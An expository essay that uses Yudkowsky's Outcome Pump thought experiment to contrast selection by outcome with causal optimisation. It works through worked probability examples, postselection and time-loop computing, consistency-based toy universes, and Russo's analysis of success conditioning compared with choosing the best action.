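In the essay's main example, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building and his mother is trapped inside. Because the pump doesn't take instructions in English, he holds up a photograph so its scanners can identify her, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

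To simplify, suppose the pump's condition is that she is outside within five minutes. Without the pump, a firefighter would carry her out in 1 case in 1,000, an explosion would throw her clear in 4 cases in 1,000, and she would otherwise still be inside. The condition then has a prior probability of 5 in 1,000, and the pump multiplies the probability of each successful history by 200. With the pump, a firefighter rescues her 20% of the time and an explosion throws her out 80% of the time. The explosion is the more common result only because it was already more likely without the pump.

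A causal optimiser with the same crude goal compares the available actions and takes the one most likely to succeed. Suppose a robot built only to get her outside can either carry her, which works 90% of the time, or ignite the gas, which works 99% of the time. It will always ignite the gas. If carrying her worked 99.5% of the time, it would always carry her instead. The pump doesn't compare actions, so it produces both results in fixed proportions, and a small change in the priors changes those proportions only slightly.

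Yudkowsky gives the pump an Emergency Regret Button. The pump almost certainly resets any history in which the owner presses the button. As the owner reaches for it after the explosion, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

Selection is enough to explain the beam, even though it looks aimed. Suppose that after an explosion the owner would manage to press the button nine times in ten. The button then removes nine tenths of the explosions, leaving 0.4 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the firefighter. Rescue becomes the likelier result, at 71%. But in every explosion that remains, something has stopped the owner from pressing the button, so anyone who looked only at those cases might suspect a malicious intelligence.

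Further conditions work the same way. If the owner rules out explosions, the remaining histories share all the probability in proportion to their priors, and in Yudkowsky's example the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He argues that a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the person making the wish doesn't think to forbid it. The condition would have to include everything the owner cares about, such as the mother's health, her state of mind and what may happen to other people along the way.

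### When the request is too improbable

Yudkowsky says that if the owner asks for something too unlikely, the time machine will break down before the outcome occurs. This also follows from the formula, because a broken pump cannot reset time, so histories in which it breaks survive along with those in which it succeeds.

Suppose the outcome has a probability of one in a million and the pump has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking. If we ignore the tiny chance of both, the outcome occurs with probability

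0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1% of the time. In the other 99% the pump breaks. A device that would break once in 10,000 ordinary uses now breaks almost every time, although nothing has put any strain on it. For the burning building, where the outcome has a prior of 5 in 1,000, the same fault rate would spoil only about 2% of attempts.

Faults also cause problems for the graded settings. With Yudkowsky's figures for the money machine, at most one payment in ten million escapes a reset. If the pump had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking, its owner would therefore end up with a broken pump at least 99.9% of the time.

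Sensors can fail too, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and the pump selects histories in which its sensors report success. If, in every 1,000 histories, the mother really gets outside in 5 and the sensors wrongly report that she is outside in 1, the pump will stop with her still in the fire about 17% of the time.

### Whether the pump influences anything

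In one of the surviving histories, a firefighter on her way home turns into the street because she smells smoke, and she smells it because the wind is blowing her way. Every event in this history has an ordinary cause, and the pump exerts no force on the firefighter or the wind. The same events could also have happened without a pump.

The influence only becomes visible when we compare many fires. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 fires under three arrangements.

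| | Carried out by a firefighter | Thrown out by an explosion | Still inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 10 | 40 | 9,950 |
| No pump; an experimenter discards the failures afterwards | 10 (20% of records kept) | 40 (80% of records kept) | 9,950 (records discarded) |
| A pump that never breaks | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

Installing the pump raises the probability that the mother gets out from 0.005 to 1, so the pump has a large causal influence on the outcome. It also influences how she gets out, since there are 7,960 more explosions than there would have been without it.

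The experimenter's 50 remaining records contain the same 20% and 80% as the pump's results, but she has no influence on any fire. If a new fire starts tomorrow, the woman inside has a 0.5% chance of getting out with the experimenter on duty, and is certain to get out with the pump. (Somebody might study the successful records and copy what people did in them, which could affect later fires, but that is a further step.)

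Discarded failures can be hard to notice. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, 2026) retells the perhaps apocryphal story of the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied the bullet holes in bombers returning from missions in the Second World War. Some parts of the aircraft had many holes. Others had almost none because aircraft hit there had not come back, not because anything had steered the bullets away.

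Selection can also happen in advance, as it did with Holly's fairy godmother. In one of Price's examples, a laboratory studies only white mice, either because an assistant picks them out of a mixed population or because the laboratory breeds no others. The sample may be the same either way, but in the second case the grey mice never exist. The pump resembles the breeder, since on the physicists' account the failed histories never happen. But a breeder acts on the genes that produce white fur, whereas the pump selects by the result.

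If resets never happen, the pump influences the outcome even though its time machine stays idle throughout every history that does happen. A speed camera that never flashes can also slow traffic, but only because drivers expect it to flash, and no such expectation can explain the pump's effect on a gas main. If time really does replay, the influence is easy to explain. The pump works by trial and error, like someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads, and gets the mother out after 200 attempts on average. Both accounts give the same probabilities, and in both the outcome depends on whether the pump is installed.

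A cruder pump selects for an outcome without making it more likely. In the comments on the essay, a reader described a version with no time machine, just sensors, a source of randomness and a bomb that destroys everything if the outcome does not occur. Survivors would always find that the mother had got out, whether by firefighter or by an explosion in the building, in the usual proportions. Installing the bomb leaves her chance of getting out at 0.005 but raises the probability that the world ends from zero to 0.995.

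The pump can also make events depend on an outcome they don't affect. For example, the weather forecaster's forecasts and the rain share a common cause, the air pressure. If someone sets a pump each evening to make it rain the next afternoon, every day is rainy. The pressure is then low on 80% of days, and she forecasts rain on 74% of all days instead of the usual 50%. A causal optimiser that seeded the clouds would leave her forecasts evenly split, because it changes only the rain and its effects. Selection by outcome also changes the things that usually come before rain.

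The pump also takes away other people's influence over whether the chosen outcome happens, and can give them influence over how it happens. Suppose a neighbour locks the front door before the owner switches on the pump, so that no firefighter can get in. Without a pump, this reduces the mother's chance of getting out from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 and has no effect on the gas main. With a pump, she gets out anyway, but locking the door raises the chance of an explosion from 80% to 100%.

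Price and Wharton describe a similar exchange in a story about Fate. You and Death each travel somewhere, and you die if you meet. If Fate has already settled that you will die, you cannot change that by going elsewhere, but you do in effect control Death's movements, because Death will go wherever you go. Price and Wharton call this a connection across a "constrained collider" (a collider is a variable with two or more causes). They deliberately leave open whether the connection counts as causation. They also allow the constraint to come in degrees, much as the owner of a pump can choose graded settings.

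### Hostile genie or fair sample?

Yudkowsky's essay sorts genies into those you can safely ask to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those too weak or stupid to matter. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. The essay opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so that a malicious genie could find no loophole.

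Some readers have objected that the pump is nothing like a malicious genie. One commenter pointed out that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out, so a pump that samples from the prior should usually produce a rescue. On this view, only very improbable wishes are dangerous. The commenter had in mind "quantilizers", a later proposal for systems that choose at random from the better-scoring ordinary actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

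The objection is right that the pump isn't hostile. Unlike a malicious genie, it can't pick the worst history that satisfies the wish regardless of how improbable that history was, because conditioning on O multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/P(O). If the wish has a prior of 1 in 200 and a nearby nuclear accident has a prior of one in a trillion, the accident's probability after conditioning is at most one in five billion. If the wish has a prior of one in a billion, the multiplier can be as high as a billion, and accidents that people normally ignore start to matter.

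A wish is safe when its owner would accept most of the ordinary ways it could come true, and even a fairly probable wish can fail this test. The mother's escape had a prior probability of 1 in 200, and four times in five the pump got her out with an explosion. If a firefighter would have reached her in 300 cases out of 1,000, and an explosion would still have got her out in only 4, she would be carried out about 99% of the time.

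The result also depends on the pump's settings. Yudkowsky's owner makes a reset less likely the farther away the mother is. If the chance of a reset falls steeply enough with distance, the pump will select violent explosions more often than rescues, even when the prior favours rescues. The commenter proposed a gentler setting, with no reset if the mother is more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes and a 99.9% chance of one otherwise. Twenty minutes is long enough for a fire engine to arrive, whereas little except an explosion could move her 100 metres in five seconds. The gentler setting also leaves one failure in a thousand without a reset. If her prior chance of getting out were 5 in 1,000, she would get out only 83% of the time, but the pump would be less likely to select freak events.

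It is less clear what the prior is. It cannot be the owner's expectations, since the owner never considered the gas main. If physics were deterministic, the exact state of the world when the pump is switched on would allow only one history, and a pump set to any other outcome could never succeed. Readers who look to quantum randomness disagree about what it would produce within five minutes. Some expect a tiny rise in temperature that sets off the gas. Others point out that neurons are small, so it might take less to change a firefighter's mind, or that the pump's sensors might be the easiest thing to disturb. Nobody has calculated which of these is most probable. The appeal to how often firefighters rescue people is therefore weaker than it looks, since those frequencies describe many different fires and the pump would be sampling continuations of this one.

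In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value. The dispute limits that argument, because a favourable prior supplies some of that information. Where firefighters are common and explosions are rare, the owner can leave a great deal out of the condition. The more improbable the wish, the less the owner can count on it coming true in a familiar way, and the more the owner has to specify.

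### Postselection in computing and physics

Computer scientists and physicists study a close relative of the pump called postselection. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* defines it as the power to discard all runs of a computation in which a given event does not occur. His first example is the task of finding values for many true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. With postselection, one can set the variables at random and keep only the runs in which the formula is true.

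If a formula has 100 variables and only one solution, a random guess is right about once in 10^30 tries. Someone who had to make each guess and discard the failures would never finish. Aaronson asks what a computer could do if discarding them took no time, as with an Outcome Pump.

PostBQP is Aaronson's name for the class of problems that a quantum computer could solve efficiently if postselection took no extra time. He proves that PostBQP equals a class called PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether at least half of the possible settings of a formula's variables make the formula true. Testing random settings is no use for telling whether the number that make it true is exactly half or one fewer.

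To show that postselection can solve PP problems, he takes a formula with n variables that is true for s of their 2^n possible settings. Two postselections leave a quantum bit with two amplitudes, numbers that determine the probabilities of measurement results and can be negative. One amplitude is proportional to s and the other to 2^n − 2s, which is positive only if fewer than half the settings make the formula true. The computer tries 2n + 1 different weightings of the two amplitudes. If the second amplitude is positive, at least one weighting makes the two nearly equal, and otherwise none does. Repeated measurements distinguish these cases.

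A faulty pump could do none of this. A pump with a one in ten thousand chance of breaking would break practically every time it was set to solve the 100-variable formula. Aaronson finds a similar problem when one postselected computation relies on the answer to another. Even an exponentially small chance of error in that answer is too large, because the computation that relies on it can magnify that chance. He also describes "anthropic computing", which applies the same method as the bomb to mathematics. People arrange to be more likely to exist if a computer gives the desired answer.

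*The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) uses postselection to describe paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. It starts from quantum teleportation, in which Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles. Alice measures her particle together with a third one, whose state she wants to send, and gets one of four equally likely results. After one of them, Bob's particle already has the right state, but after the other three he has to correct it once Alice has told him which result she got. If only the first result ever occurred, Bob would have the state before Alice sent any message, and even before she had the third particle.

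Experimenters can simulate such a loop by keeping only the quarter of runs in which Alice gets the first result. Like the experimenter with the fire records, they are selecting from runs that have already happened, and nothing has travelled back in time. In a real loop of this kind, the laws of physics would rule out the other results, as the pump does.

Lloyd and colleagues' loops share two other features with the pump. Anything that happens in a loop could also happen, with some probability, in ordinary quantum mechanics, and self-contradictory events do not happen. Suppose a time traveller tries to shoot her grandfather before he has had children, with a gun that normally misfires once in 1,000 shots. If the only alternatives are a misfire and a contradiction, the gun misfires every time.

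A computer with access to such loops could solve any problem in PP. The physicist David Deutsch had earlier proposed a different theory of time loops, which requires only that the state entering the loop match the state leaving it. A computer using his loops could solve every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. Lloyd and colleagues consider even their own loops too powerful, and take this as a reason to expect them, if they exist at all, only in exceptional places such as the singularities of black holes.

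## Universes ruled by consistency instead of cause and effect

The Outcome Pump removes some histories, but in every history that remains, each event still follows from earlier ones. Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012) describes worlds where some events do not. Its main example is the Time-Turner from the Harry Potter novels, an hourglass that takes its wearer back one hour for each turn. It cannot change the past. If a wizard leaves at nine and arrives at eight, he was there at eight all along.

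A time machine that changed the past would be easier to simulate than a Time-Turner, which doesn't change it. A computer could save the state of the world every nanosecond. When somebody set off at nine for eight o'clock, it would reload the eight o'clock state and add the traveller. It would still calculate one state after another in its own time. A Time-Turner rules out such an order, because the state at eight includes a traveller from nine, and the state at nine depends on the state at eight. Causal graphs cannot contain cycles, so Yudkowsky concludes that no causal graph describes a world with Time-Turners.

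A commenter on *Causal Universes* replied that one can avoid the cycle by drawing arrows to the traveller's arrival from all the possible later worlds. But anyone using this graph has to work out which arrivals fit the rest of history before filling in that one node.

### Checking complete histories

Yudkowsky's small example uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell is dead. Yudkowsky takes a four-by-four grid that lasts three ticks and changes one rule so that one cell on the second tick takes its state from the same cell on the third tick.

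Nobody can run this world forwards, but a computer can check every possible history and discard those that break a rule. A history consists of 16 cells at three ticks, or 48 bits, so there are 2^48 candidates, about 281 trillion.

Very few of them are consistent. The first tick determines the state of every cell on the second tick except the odd one, so it also determines how many living neighbours the odd cell has on that tick. If the odd cell has three, it must be alive on the third tick, and therefore also on the second. If it has fewer than two or more than three, it must be dead on both. If it has exactly two, it keeps its state, so it can be either alive on both ticks or dead on both. Each of the 65,536 possible first ticks therefore leads to one or two consistent histories.

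Where two consistent histories are possible, nothing in that world explains why one occurs and not the other. Igor Novikov, Kip Thorne and their colleagues met the same problem with billiard balls that travel through a wormhole into their own past. They found several consistent paths for a ball that collides with its earlier self, though one might expect none, as Baumeler and Wolf (2016) recount in *Computational tameness of classical non-causal models*.

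A different rule can leave no possible history. Suppose the odd cell takes the opposite of the state it will have on the third tick. With two living neighbours, it would have to both keep its state and reverse it, so no first tick can give it two living neighbours. The beginning of this world depends on what would come after it, although nothing travels back to change the beginning. Intervention also fails as a test for causal influence, because setting the first tick to a forbidden pattern leaves no history to examine.

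Unlike the Outcome Pump, the consistency check has no prior. It sorts histories into possible and impossible ones but gives no probabilities for the possible ones.

### Time loops that find answers

*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) describes how a stable time loop could solve a hard search problem. Each candidate solution has a number, and a machine receives one of these numbers from its own future. If the candidate is a solution, the machine sends its number back unchanged. Otherwise it sends back the next number, returning to zero after the last. The loop is stable only if the machine sends back the same number it received, so the machine must receive the number of a solution, and it checks only that one candidate.

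In *Chapter 17* of Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Harry tries this and fails. He has a classmate multiply two secret three-digit primes, and plans to receive the factors from his future self. Instead he gets a note warning him not to mess with time, which frightens him so much that he copies it out and sends it back. This history is also consistent, because the loop includes Harry, and consistency applies to what he actually does with the note, not to the procedure he planned.

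Some loops have no single consistent state, but Deutsch's theory still allows them because only the probabilities entering and leaving the loop have to match. For example, a man who would travel back and prevent his own birth is born with probability one half, so he makes the trip with probability one half, which gives him a one-half chance of being born.

We can use Deutsch's rule to calculate what a faulty machine would do. Suppose there are a million candidates and one solution, and once in 10,000 times the machine wrongly moves on from the solution. For the probabilities to match, the machine must arrive at the solution as often as it leaves it, which makes the solution 10,000 times as likely as any particular wrong candidate. But there are 999,999 wrong candidates, so the solution comes up only about 1% of the time. An Outcome Pump with the same odds and fault rate does equally badly.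 Aaronson and Watrous show that error correction can protect such computations against small faults.

Deutsch's loops can also shorten computations that take an enormous number of steps. The machine receives a snapshot of the computation's memory and one extra bit. It performs one step and sends the new snapshot back in time with the same bit. If the computation has finished, the machine instead sets the bit to the answer and sends back the starting snapshot. In the only stable arrangement, every snapshot in the computation is equally likely and the extra bit always holds the correct answer. The loops can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an exponential amount of time.

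In *PHYS771 Lecture 19*, Aaronson uses the film *Star Trek IV* to ask where the work of solving a problem gets done in a time loop. Time travellers give the formula for a new plexiglass to the company that is going to invent it. The story contains no contradiction, but a hard problem has been solved without anyone taking the time to work it out. Aaronson argues that nature has to solve the problem to keep the loop consistent.

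This comes close to optimisation without an optimiser, since the number that arrives depends on which candidates are solutions, although the machine never compares them. But the loop favours correct answers only because the builder chose a program that would produce them. If the builder had programmed the machine to return wrong candidates unchanged and move on from correct ones, a wrong candidate would arrive just as reliably.

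How much a loop can compute also depends on what counts as consistent and how large the loop can be. Baumeler and Wolf require exactly one consistent state, with no probabilities. Such a loop can efficiently solve only problems in which each answer, yes or no, has exactly one proof that is easy to check. Factoring can be put in this form, but computer scientists doubt that the hardest search problems can. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, put no limit on the size of Deutsch's loops. They prove that these loops could solve exactly the problems that reduce to deciding whether a given program ever stops, a problem no ordinary computer can solve.

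### A mind with neither inputs nor outputs

In 2020 Donald Hobson worked out what a mind could be in a universe without cause and effect. An ordinary agent has inputs, which affect it, and outputs, through which it affects other things. This distinction depends on causation, so Hobson's mind has only "aputs", which are correlations between the mind and parts of the outside world, enforced by the laws of physics.

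Suppose there are n aputs, each either 0 or 1, and let B^n be the set of all n-bit strings. Hobson represents a mind by S, the subset of B^n that it permits. A computer checking every history of the universe discards those in which the aputs form a string outside S. The rest of the universe also permits only some strings, which form the set h. Only strings in both sets, written h ∩ S, can occur.

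The best mind is then the set S that gives the highest value of

Σ w(h) U(h ∩ S),

where the sum runs over every h in H, and S must belong to C.

H is the collection of hypotheses about what the rest of the universe permits, and w(h) is the weight of each hypothesis h. Hobson suggests making w(h) larger when a simpler program can recognise the strings in h. U is the utility function, which assigns a number to a whole *set* of strings rather than to each string separately. C contains the sets S that can physically be built. In a universe with ordinary causation, C contains only minds with exactly one output for each input. If the mind has to run on a reversible computer, different inputs must also lead to different outputs. Hobson modelled the rule on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

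### The sixteen two-bit minds

Suppose the commuter is a mind with two aputs. The first bit is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the second is 1 if he carries an umbrella and 0 if he doesn't. A mind may permit or forbid each of the four possible strings, so there are 16 possible minds.

Four of these are the ordinary causal agents, which have exactly one output for each input if we treat the weather as the input. The commuter either never carries an umbrella ({00, 10}), always carries one ({01, 11}), carries one only in the rain ({00, 11}), or carries one only when it is dry ({01, 10}).

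If we require *at most* one output for each input, there are three possibilities for each kind of weather (he carries the umbrella, he leaves it at home, or the mind permits neither), which makes nine minds in all. One of the five additional minds, {00}, permits only a dry day without an umbrella. Nothing the commuter could do on a rainy day is consistent with his being this mind, so the check discards every rainy history and he never gets wet. Hobson points out that an agent with something like an Outcome Pump would have this power to rule out inputs.

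The seven remaining minds permit both outputs for at least one input. The largest, {00, 01, 10, 11}, permits everything, so h ∩ S = h and the mind makes no difference to what can happen.

A set doesn't show which bit is the input. The set {00, 11} describes a commuter who takes his umbrella exactly when it rains, but it would also describe one whose umbrella makes it rain. To tell which way the influence runs, we need other facts, such as how air pressure affects the weather.

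Suppose, as before, that carrying the umbrella scores −3 and getting wet scores −10. Hobson doesn't specify how U should value a set with several strings, so suppose it takes their average. In a universe that permits all four strings, the commuter who carries an umbrella only in the rain scores −1.5, and the rain-preventing mind {00} scores 0. Now give a weight of 0.9 to this hypothesis and 0.1 to a second one, that it will rain whatever happens. The umbrella carrier's total is 0.9 × (−1.5) + 0.1 × (−3) = −1.65. Under the second hypothesis, {00} shares no permitted strings with the rest of the universe, so its total is 0.1 × U(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The rule therefore ranks {00} above the umbrella carrier whenever U(∅) is above −16.5.

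The empty set means that no consistent history contains the mind working as designed. Perhaps nobody built it, or it broke, as an overtaxed Outcome Pump does. Hobson adds that the mind can do nothing about a consistent history in which nobody ever switches it on.

That concession weakens the prevention of rain, because rainy histories in which the commuter's mind is switched off would also pass the check. {00} would then guarantee only that it never rains while the mind is running. Similarly, a beach kiosk that opens only in fine weather never trades in the rain, but it doesn't control the weather. To prevent rain, something would have to guarantee that the mind exists and works in every history.

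A mind can also be the empty set. It permits nothing, so it cannot work in any history. The rule selects it only if having no working mind is better than anything a working mind could achieve. In the commuter's case, that would require U(∅) to be above zero.

### Where the optimising happens

Hobson's formalism can describe a mind without first dividing its connections into causes and effects. Ordinary agents are then a special case, alongside minds that rule out some of their own inputs. But having a set of permitted strings does not make something an optimiser. A wire that lights a lamp whenever a sensor detects rain has the same set, {00, 11}, as the commuter who carries his umbrella only in the rain.

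The wire and the commuter differ in why each has that set. In Hobson's formalism, the set is chosen by maximising over S. Whatever does the maximising works out what each available set would lead to and picks the best. Changing S from outside changes which histories can occur, so the choice of S causally influences the outcome in the ordinary sense, and the designer who makes that choice is a causal optimiser.

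Suppose U(∅) is −10. With a 0.1 weight on certain rain, {00} has the highest score, −1. If the designer learns that the weight should be 0.5, {00} falls to −5 while the umbrella carrier scores −2.25, so the designer changes the plan. An already built copy of {00} doesn't change. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the designer is therefore an agent and the finished set is not.

One could reply that the mind does the maximising and S only records the result. Something inside the mind must then compare the sets. It might compare them step by step, which is ordinary causal optimisation. It might instead use a loop in which only the best set is stable, like the machine Aaronson and Watrous describe, but then someone has to design the loop for that purpose. (A suitable loop could conceivably arise by accident, but nothing would then have selected it for its results.) The number of sets to compare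 also grows quickly. With two input bits and two output bits, there are 256 ordinary deterministic policies but 65,536 sets.

### Why ordinary agents act before they see the result

Hobson introduces causal order by restricting C, while *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) derives part of it from consistency alone. The argument uses process functions, which physicists introduced to describe communication that may include time loops. A process function must give exactly one consistent history whatever the people connected to it choose to do.

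The table gives the strings in h ∩ S for four simple minds in four simple worlds. The first bit is now what the mind observes and the second is what it does.

| | World always shows 0 | World always shows 1 | World copies the action | World reverses the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mind always does 0** | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| **Mind always does 1** | 01 | 11 | 11 | 01 |
| **Mind copies what it observes** | 00 | 11 | 00 or 11 | none |
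| **Mind reverses what it observes** | 01 | 10 | none | 01 or 10 |

A copying mind in a reversing world has no consistent history, which makes it a one-bit version of the time traveller who prevents his own birth. If the mind reverses too, there are two consistent histories and nothing determines which one happens. Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025), in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, explain that if a single mind is free to respond in any way, there is always exactly one history only if the world shows the mind something fixed, which cannot depend on what the mind goes on to do.

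Wilson considers an agent that acts on its memory, observes the result and updates its memory. There must be exactly one consistent history, however the environment responds to the action. Suppose the action could depend on the observation it leads to, with observation A producing action 1 and observation B producing action 2. If an environment returned A after action 1 and B after action 2, both histories would be consistent, which breaks the requirement. So the action can depend on memory but not on the observation that follows it. In the table, only the minds that always do the same thing have exactly one history in every world.

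Wilson also proves the converse. If we treat agents as the same when they are indistinguishable in every environment, deterministic agents of this kind correspond one-to-one with single-input process functions. For a single agent, causal order within a round therefore follows from requiring exactly one history in every possible environment, and need not be assumed separately. Hobson's {00} can rule out rain only because it fails this requirement, since it has no history in a world where rain is certain.

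With three or more agents, consistency no longer forces a definite order. A simple ring, in which each agent's action determines what the next one observes, still fails. If all three copy what they observe, there are two consistent histories, and if one of them reverses it, there are none. But *What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Lugano process, in which each agent can influence both of the others and there is always exactly one consistent history. Whether one agent's signal reaches another depends on the third agent, and these conditions never allow a complete loop of signals.

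Wilson turns this into a game in which three agents each observe a random bit and output a bit. If most of the bits observed are 0, each agent must output the bit that the previous agent in the circle observed. If most are 1, each must output the opposite of what the next agent observed. If the agents act in a definite order, the first has to act knowing only its own bit, and the team wins at most three quarters of the time. Under the Lugano process, an agent outputs 1 exactly when the previous agent observed 1 and the next observed 0, and the team always wins.

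The advantage depends on keeping the agents' memories separate between rounds. Wilson notes that if agents could share memories, those acting in an ordinary order could record the bits during practice rounds and also win every time. The winning arrangement came from earlier work in physics, and Wilson leaves open how efficiently anyone could construct or learn others like it.

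## Conditioning on success compared with optimising for it

The Outcome Pump and the time loops produce success by ruling out the histories that fail. Without such a device, people can keep records of ordinary attempts, discard the failures and copy the actions in the records that remain. Only the copying affects later attempts. Someone who copies in this way will not succeed every time, and will usually do worse than someone who picks the best action.

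Suppose an angler tosses a coin each morning to choose between worms and bread as bait. She catches a fish on 60% of mornings with worms and 20% of mornings with bread.

| | Mornings | Caught a fish | Caught nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Bread | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

Overall, she succeeds 40% of the time. If we keep only the 400 mornings with a catch, her success rate is 100%, and she used worms on 300 of those mornings, or 75%.

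Her nephew reads only the pages that record a catch and copies the proportions of each bait, so he chooses at random each morning, with a 75% chance of using worms. He catches a fish on 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of mornings. A neighbour reads the whole logbook, compares the two baits and always uses worms, so he catches a fish on 60% of mornings. The neighbour is a causal optimiser because he chooses the bait for its effect on the catch.

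| | Mornings with worms | Mornings with a catch |
|---|---|---|
| The angler, tossing a coin | 50% | 40% |
| Her successful mornings only | 75% | 100% |
| The nephew, copying those mornings | 75% | 50% |
| The neighbour, choosing the better bait | 100% | 60% |

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls the nephew's method "success conditioning". AI developers use it widely under other names. For example, they sample many answers from a language model, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them.

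Russo states the method in terms of policies. A policy is a decision rule that may include an element of chance, like the angler's coin. If π₀ is the policy that produced the records, the success-conditioned policy π₊ takes action a in situation s with probability

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the success rate after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average success rate in that situation, both under the old policy. An action's probability therefore rises if its success rate is above average and falls if it is below. For worms, the new probability is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75.

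### Luck that nobody can copy

Keeping only the successful mornings raises the share with worms from 50% to 75% and the success rate of both baits to 100%. The nephew can copy the choice of bait, but not the luck of a fish swimming past. Of the 60 percentage points between the angler's 40% success rate and the 100% among the selected mornings, 10 come from better bait and 50 from luck. Russo makes the same general point, that imitating successful histories "cannot re-create the luck".

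The nephew also does worse than the neighbour, because he still uses bread on a quarter of mornings. The pages he reads contain 100 catches with bread and none of the 400 failures. If he knew that his aunt had used both baits equally often, he could conclude that worms are better, because she made 300 catches with worms and 100 with bread, and he could use worms every day. But then he would be comparing the baits, as the neighbour does, instead of copying.

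Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dichotomy of Control* that a good policy should maximise over what it controls and average over what it doesn't. The neighbour does this when he chooses the bait with the higher average catch. Conditioning on success doesn't distinguish between controlled and uncontrolled factors, so it favours mornings with hungry fish just as it favours mornings with worms as bait.

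When the outcome depends only on the actions, copying the successful actions can reproduce all of the success. Someone who dials three digits at random opens a combination lock about once in 1,000 tries. Anyone who copies the successful try will open it every time, because the luck was in the choice of digits, which the record preserves. Russo points out that text generation is deterministic in this way, since whatever word a language model chooses is added to the text.

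Copying successes can still work well when the environment involves a little luck. If one action succeeds 99% of the time and the other 1%, copying the successes gives a success rate of 98%. More generally, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that systems that repeatedly learn from the goals they happened to reach behave almost optimally if their environment is close enough to deterministic. In some environments with more randomness, a tiny change in the odds can make performance change abruptly.

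In longer tasks, luck also affects which situations appear in the successful records. Most mountaineers who reached a summit had good weather, so their diaries contain few storms. Someone who learns from the diaries will still meet storms at the usual rate, and may handle them badly, having read about so few. Russo proves that the possible loss in performance from imperfect learning grows with this mismatch between the situations in the records and those the learner will meet. The mismatch disappears when the environment is deterministic.

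### Why copying sometimes changes almost nothing

Russo's main example of failure is a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5%. A player who uses both equally often wins 50% of the time. Of her wins, 50.5% come from the better machine, so someone who copies her winning choices will use that machine 50.5% of the time and win 50.005% of the time. Always using the better machine would raise the win rate to 50.5%, so copying achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

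Copying helps so little here because a win is weak evidence about which machine the player used. An optimiser who knows the two win rates only has to pick the machine with the higher rate, however close they are.

Russo uses a quantity called action-influence to measure how much the choice of action matters. It is the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the old policy takes each action, divided by the square of the average success rate. The success rates of the angler's two baits are each 20 percentage points from the average of 40%, so the action-influence is 0.2² / 0.4² = 0.25. For the slot machines it is 0.0001.

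Russo proves that action-influence equals both the relative improvement from copying and the amount by which the policy changes. The nephew's success rate is 50% and his aunt's is 40%, a relative improvement of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Russo measures the change in policy with the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. Each bait's probability changed by 0.25 from 0.5, so the divergence is 0.0625 / 0.5 + 0.0625 / 0.5 = 0.25.

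In tasks with several steps, the equality applies in each situation to the improvement from using the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. Using the new policy throughout improves the success rate by at least as much. Action-influence can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

The table applies the calculation to other pairs of actions, again assuming that people have tried both equally often.

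| Success rates of the two actions | Average before copying | After copying | Always taking the better action | Share of the gap closed | Action-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 6% and 2% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% and 0% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 1 |
| 96% and 92% | 94% | 94.04% | 96% | 2% | 0.0005 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 50% | 50.005% | 50.5% | 1% | 0.0001 |

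In these cases, the share of the gap that copying closes is the difference between the two success rates divided by their sum. If one action never works, copying finds the best policy at once. If both nearly always work, copying hardly helps, even when one fails twice as often as the other, as in the row with 96% and 92%. The failures would be much more informative there, but copying successes doesn't use them.

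Although the nephew never compares the baits, his policy is the solution to an optimisation problem. Many learning algorithms look for the best improvement they can make without moving too far from the old policy, and their designers call the permitted range a trust region. Russo proves that success conditioning makes the largest possible improvement within such a region, where the chi-squared divergence measures distance and the action-influence sets the limit. (In longer tasks, "improvement" here means a first-order estimate, which ignores how the new policy changes the situations that arise.)

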